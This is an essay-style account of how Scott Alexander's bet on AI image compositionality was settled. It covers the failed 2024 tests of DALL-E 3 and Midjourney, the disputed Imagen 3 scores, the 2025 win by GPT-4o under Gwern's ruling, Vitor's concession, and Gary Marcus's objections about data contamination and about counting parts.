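Edwin Chen of Surge AI returned to the bet in January 2024 because a forecasting contest on Astral Codex Ten had asked whether any AI would win it by the end of 2023. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024), he tested Midjourney and DALL-E 3, OpenAI's successor to DALL-E 2. Each model made ten images per prompt, and five Surge graders rated every image.

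| Date | Model | Judge | Score | Prompts failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | Surge graders | 0/5 | All five |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge graders | 2/5 | Raven (no key in its mouth), llama (no bell on its tail), fox (never both held and in lipstick) |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | The person who ran the prompts | 4/5 | Raven (several mistakes) |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3/5 | Raven (not stained glass), fox (no lipstick) |
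| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing | 5/5 | None |

None of Midjourney's 50 images was right. Most of its astronauts had merged with their foxes, and one farmer picture had a basketball in place of the sun.

DALL-E 3 got nine of its ten cat pictures and two of its ten farmer pictures right, but none of the thirty images for the other three prompts. Its overall success rate was 22%. A model with a 22% success rate on every prompt would have had a better than 99% chance of winning, so DALL-E 3 lost because nearly all its successes were on the cat prompt.

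Two of the fox images came close, and Chen expected people to argue about them, so he asked members of Surge AI's image team to describe them. One person described the fox in the first image as wearing red lipstick, but it was floating in front of the astronaut. In the second, the astronaut was holding the fox, but one person thought it had a cherry in its mouth and another thought its tongue was sticking out. DALL-E 3 could apparently show the fox wearing lipstick or being held, but not both in one picture.

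### The forecasters who expected a win in 2023

Many forecasters had expected Chen to say yes. The Metaculus forecasting question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) opened on 22 December 2022 and drew 85 forecasters. It displays a community prediction of 90%. Alexander recalls that users of prediction markets gave 62%. Neither figure has a date, so they may differ only because they come from different days, and neither shows how confident people were at the start of the year.

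The question resolved No, and some market users were furious. Astral Codex Ten quotes one who asked "Are you kidding me?" and another who insulted Chen. They complained that Chen was too strict, which is arguable for the foxes but not for the raven or the llama, since no image had the key anywhere on the raven or the bell anywhere near the llama's tail. Forecasters also had to predict how Chen would grade, because the question closed before he published his verdict. Still, those confident of a win in 2023 had expected faster progress. Chen remained confident that Alexander would win by 2025.

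### Imagen 3

The results from late 2024 are less formal. A Discord user told Alexander that a version of Google's Imagen had passed in September, but hadn't posted the images and couldn't remember all the details. In December, someone ran the five prompts through Imagen 3 and scored it 4 out of 5. Alexander later gave what appear to be the same images 3 out of 5.

Alexander and the person who ran the prompts disagreed only about the fox. Alexander saw no lipstick on it, while the other accepted the picture. Both accepted the cat, the farmer and the llama, which finally had a bell on its tail. Both rejected the raven, though Alexander's objection was that the picture wasn't stained glass.

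Either score would have been enough to win, even with only four images per prompt instead of ten. This makes a fair case that a model could meet the terms about six months before the deadline, but no independent grader had looked at the images. Alexander tried to reach Chen for a ruling, couldn't, and decided to let the bet continue. Even with a ruling, he would have needed Vitor's consent to settle early, because the terms set the test for 1 June 2025.

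### Gwern's ruling

On 1 June 2025 a reader made the images with GPT-4o, all five on the first try, and Alexander scored them 5 out of 5. Gwern, the judge named in the original terms, agreed that Alexander had "clearly won the bet". The only detail Gwern discussed was the colour of the basketball, which he was willing to call red after allowing for the picture's overall yellow tint.

Some readers on Astral Codex Ten judged the images more strictly. One thought the ball was plainly orange. Another noticed that the dark lines in the stained glass often didn't connect, as the metal strips in a real window must, and would have given 4 out of 5. A third thought the factory looked more like an old boiler room. These complaints are reasonable under a standard of "correct in every particular", but Alexander needed only three of the five to win. GPT-4o also had nine unused tries on each prompt.

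The first-try successes suggest that GPT-4o was more reliable than the bet required. A model that gets half its images right would produce five in a row only 3% of the time, so GPT-4o was probably right more often than not on prompts like these. A success rate of just under 7% per image would have given a model an even chance of winning the bet. Alexander took the first-try successes as a reason to think the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which he thought had gotten some scenes right by coincidence.

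### Was GPT-4o just a bigger model?

Alexander's post gives May 2025 as the release date of the model that won, but OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) is dated 25 March. In a post also titled *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had shown impressive examples of GPT-4o's image output in May 2024, then taken more than ten months to let people use it.

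When people asked ChatGPT for a picture, its language model rewrote the request as a prompt and sent it to DALL-E 3, a separate image generator. With GPT-4o, OpenAI put image generation inside the language model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) calls this a new approach and describes the generator as embedded "deep in the architecture". OpenAI trained the model on online images and text together, so that it learned how images relate to language and to each other. OpenAI then used what it called "aggressive post-training", meaning further training to shape the model's behaviour.

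The launch post doesn't explain how the model produces a picture. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, the best outside guess is that it works in two stages. GPT-4o first generates a rough image patch by patch, from the top left to the bottom right, much as a language model writes a sentence word by word. A diffusion model, the noise-removing type that DALL-E 2 used, then finishes the image. If that's right, the part of the system that processes the prompt also determines what appears where in the picture.

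This complicates the claim that "you really do just need scale". In 2022 Alexander had predicted a bigger model that was otherwise much like DALL-E 2, but GPT-4o has a different design and extra training. OpenAI's launch post doesn't give the model's size or the computing power used to train it, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the improvement came from scaling and how much from these other changes.

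But the design wasn't a scientific revolution either. Google's Parti had already built pictures one token at a time in 2022, and Imagen 3, a diffusion model, may have met the bet's terms without putting the generator inside a language model. The result also fits rather well with Alexander's first guess about the stained-glass windows, that a slightly better language model would fix most of the errors. The claim that ordinary engineering progress would be enough has held up, though the stronger claim about scale alone is unproven for image models.

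### Vitor's reply

Alexander announced the result on 8 July 2025 and asked Vitor to email him about the $100. Vitor replied in the comments, "I concede the bet." Neither the concession nor Alexander's response to it mentions whether Vitor paid.

Vitor then criticised Alexander's behaviour in 2022. Alexander had claimed victory without contacting Vitor, who "woke up one day" to find hundreds of comments treating the bet as over. Vitor had expected the two of them to deal with each other as peers and came to feel like a prop for the blog. Vitor also complained that Alexander had apologised to famous people but never to Vitor. The 2022 retraction did include the words "Sorry to Vitor and others", but half a sentence in an open thread is easy to miss and was hardly a personal apology.

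Vitor also denied ever agreeing that robots could replace the humans. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander accepted that he had slightly changed the terms without consulting Vitor, called this bad behaviour and apologised. This almost resolves the conflict between Alexander's two accounts of the robots. The change did not affect the final result, because the later models could draw people.

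Vitor admitted to having been too pessimistic about image models, "but not by a lot", and thought the prompts had been a bit too easy. Vitor also said that a two-year bet would have gone the other way, which is likely but not certain. DALL-E 3 had fallen one prompt short in January 2024, and nobody claimed a pass until September. But OpenAI had shown images made by GPT-4o in May 2024, a few weeks before a two-year bet would have ended, and the terms allowed Alexander to ask someone with access to run the prompts. Nobody has published a test of that early version on the prompts.

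Vitor still thought compositionality was one of the main weaknesses of current AI, including language models. As an example, Vitor had asked Anthropic's Claude to add a small feature to a script. Claude explained its changes nicely but returned a script about half as long, which didn't run. Vitor thought Claude had lost track of the unstated instruction to leave everything else alone. Vitor expected developers to fix failures like this one, but expected similar ones to appear elsewhere, and thought progress on the fundamentals was "noticeably slowing down". The claim about slowing progress was a poor forecast, since AI abilities advanced very quickly over the following year and a half.

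### Memory or habit?

Alexander saw the win as more support for his view that real understanding is just deeper pattern matching. AI had repeatedly done things that critics said it could never do without understanding. In 2020 Marcus had taken GPT-2's failure to add two and one as a sign that researchers should try other approaches. Alexander notes that by 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao was comparing work with AI to advising a mediocre graduate student.

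Alexander called GPT-4o's failure on the harder prompt, with a lipsticked fox reading a newspaper, the "one discordant note". He attributed it to something like limited working memory, by analogy with mathematics, where he thinks AIs tend to fail at about the same point as people. For example, both can multiply two-digit numbers in their heads, but not three-digit ones. If he's right, GPT-4o should do better when it plans the picture first.

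Readers found some support for this. One asked ChatGPT to rewrite the fox prompt in more detail before drawing it, and the result impressed others. Another tried five of Marcus's examples on o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and told it to plan carefully. It got three of the five right on the first attempt.

But limited memory can't explain all the errors. Readers reported that ChatGPT could rarely draw a clock showing any time other than about ten past ten, the time on most clocks in advertisements. One person asked for ten to five and got a clock with its hands in the usual place and the numbers moved around. Drawing a clock face requires very little memory. The model seems to have had a strong tendency that the prompt couldn't override, which is also why DALL-E 2 had put the lipstick on the astronaut.

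### Marcus's objections

Marcus replied the next day. He did not dispute the result of the bet, but he accused Alexander of proving a modest claim, that AI could now draw five scenes, and then celebrating a much larger one, that it had mastered compositionality. Alexander had left himself open to this criticism by saying in his first sentence that the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality".

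Marcus also raised the problem of data contamination. Once a prompt is public, it can end up in a model's training data, and developers can pay people to produce extra examples of anything their model is known to get wrong. Success on a famous prompt may then show only that the model was trained on the answer.

This is a good reason to distrust tests with published questions, but it probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's success. A reader with the same worry tried a new prompt, a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, and the picture convinced them. Another reader got a picture of an elephant in mascara, holding a football over its head in a waiting room and talking to a pirate with a newspaper. Marcus himself reported a success with a prompt that put a scientist in a nightclub and balanced a red basketball on the blue frisbee in the scientist's hands.

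People may have been more likely to post the successes, but a model that had only memorised the bet's prompts should have done badly on all of these. OpenAI might have trained GPT-4o on many other odd combinations, but if that training lets it draw new ones, it has learned a good part of the skill. As a precaution for future bets, one reader suggested that the two sides agree on ten prompts, publish five chosen at random, and settle the bet on the five kept secret.

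Marcus's point about general ability is stronger. He asked GPT-4o for a stage with five characters in a fixed order: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child holding a donkey, and a doctor holding a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the man had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. All three mistakes made the characters more normal, which looks like the same tendency that spoiled the clocks. GPT-4o also misread its own pictures when Marcus asked it to find the errors.

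One reader gave ChatGPT slightly altered versions of the examples Marcus had complained about in 2022. It stacked the coloured blocks correctly and drew a horse riding a cowboy. The reader concluded that GPT-4o could now distinguish an astronaut riding a horse from a horse riding an astronaut, and that its remaining mistakes were often failures to draw something it had understood. When the reader asked for a watch showing 3:20 as a diagram written in code, the hands were no longer stuck at ten past ten.

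That test is weak evidence, because the time in the diagram was still wrong and the reader wasn't sure which model ChatGPT had used. The distinction also wouldn't help an illustrator, who would have an unusable picture either way.

### How much can image models handle?

OpenAI claimed at launch that GPT-4o could handle 10 to 20 objects in a picture, while other systems struggled with five to eight. The published examples suggest that the number of objects is a poor guide to difficulty.

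| Prompt | Model and date | Things to draw, including the setting | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bet's five prompts | GPT-4o, June 2025 | 3 or 4 each | Right on the first try |
| Elephant and pirate | ChatGPT, July 2025 | 6 | Right, according to readers |
| Fox with newspaper | GPT-4o, July 2025 | 6 | Not quite right |
| Five characters on a stage | GPT-4o, July 2025 | 8 | Wrong four times out of four |
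| Horse, astronaut, pelican and bicycle | ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | 4 | Right |

The stage scene has fewer objects than the range OpenAI gave, and GPT-4o's reported errors were wrong numbers of arms, heads and wheels. By mid-2025, image models could put unusual things together fairly easily but still had difficulty giving one thing an unusual number of parts.

The last prompt in the table was for a horse riding an astronaut who is riding a pelican that is riding a bicycle. In 2022, a horse riding an astronaut had been Marcus's standard example of what image models couldn't draw, and this prompt adds the pelican and the bicycle. Willison (2026) shared the picture, in which all the riders are in the right order. The astronaut has strangely gripping toes, and the model added an unrequested road sign that reads "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS".

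A picture that someone posted because they found it funny doesn't show how often the model succeeds, but its composition is much harder than anything in the bet.

Marcus predicted in July 2025 that failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limits inherent in language models. He had found half a dozen in GPT-4o in less than an hour. The prediction has about a year left to run. It concerns how quickly a determined critic can find a prompt that fails, so a few impressive pictures can't refute it.
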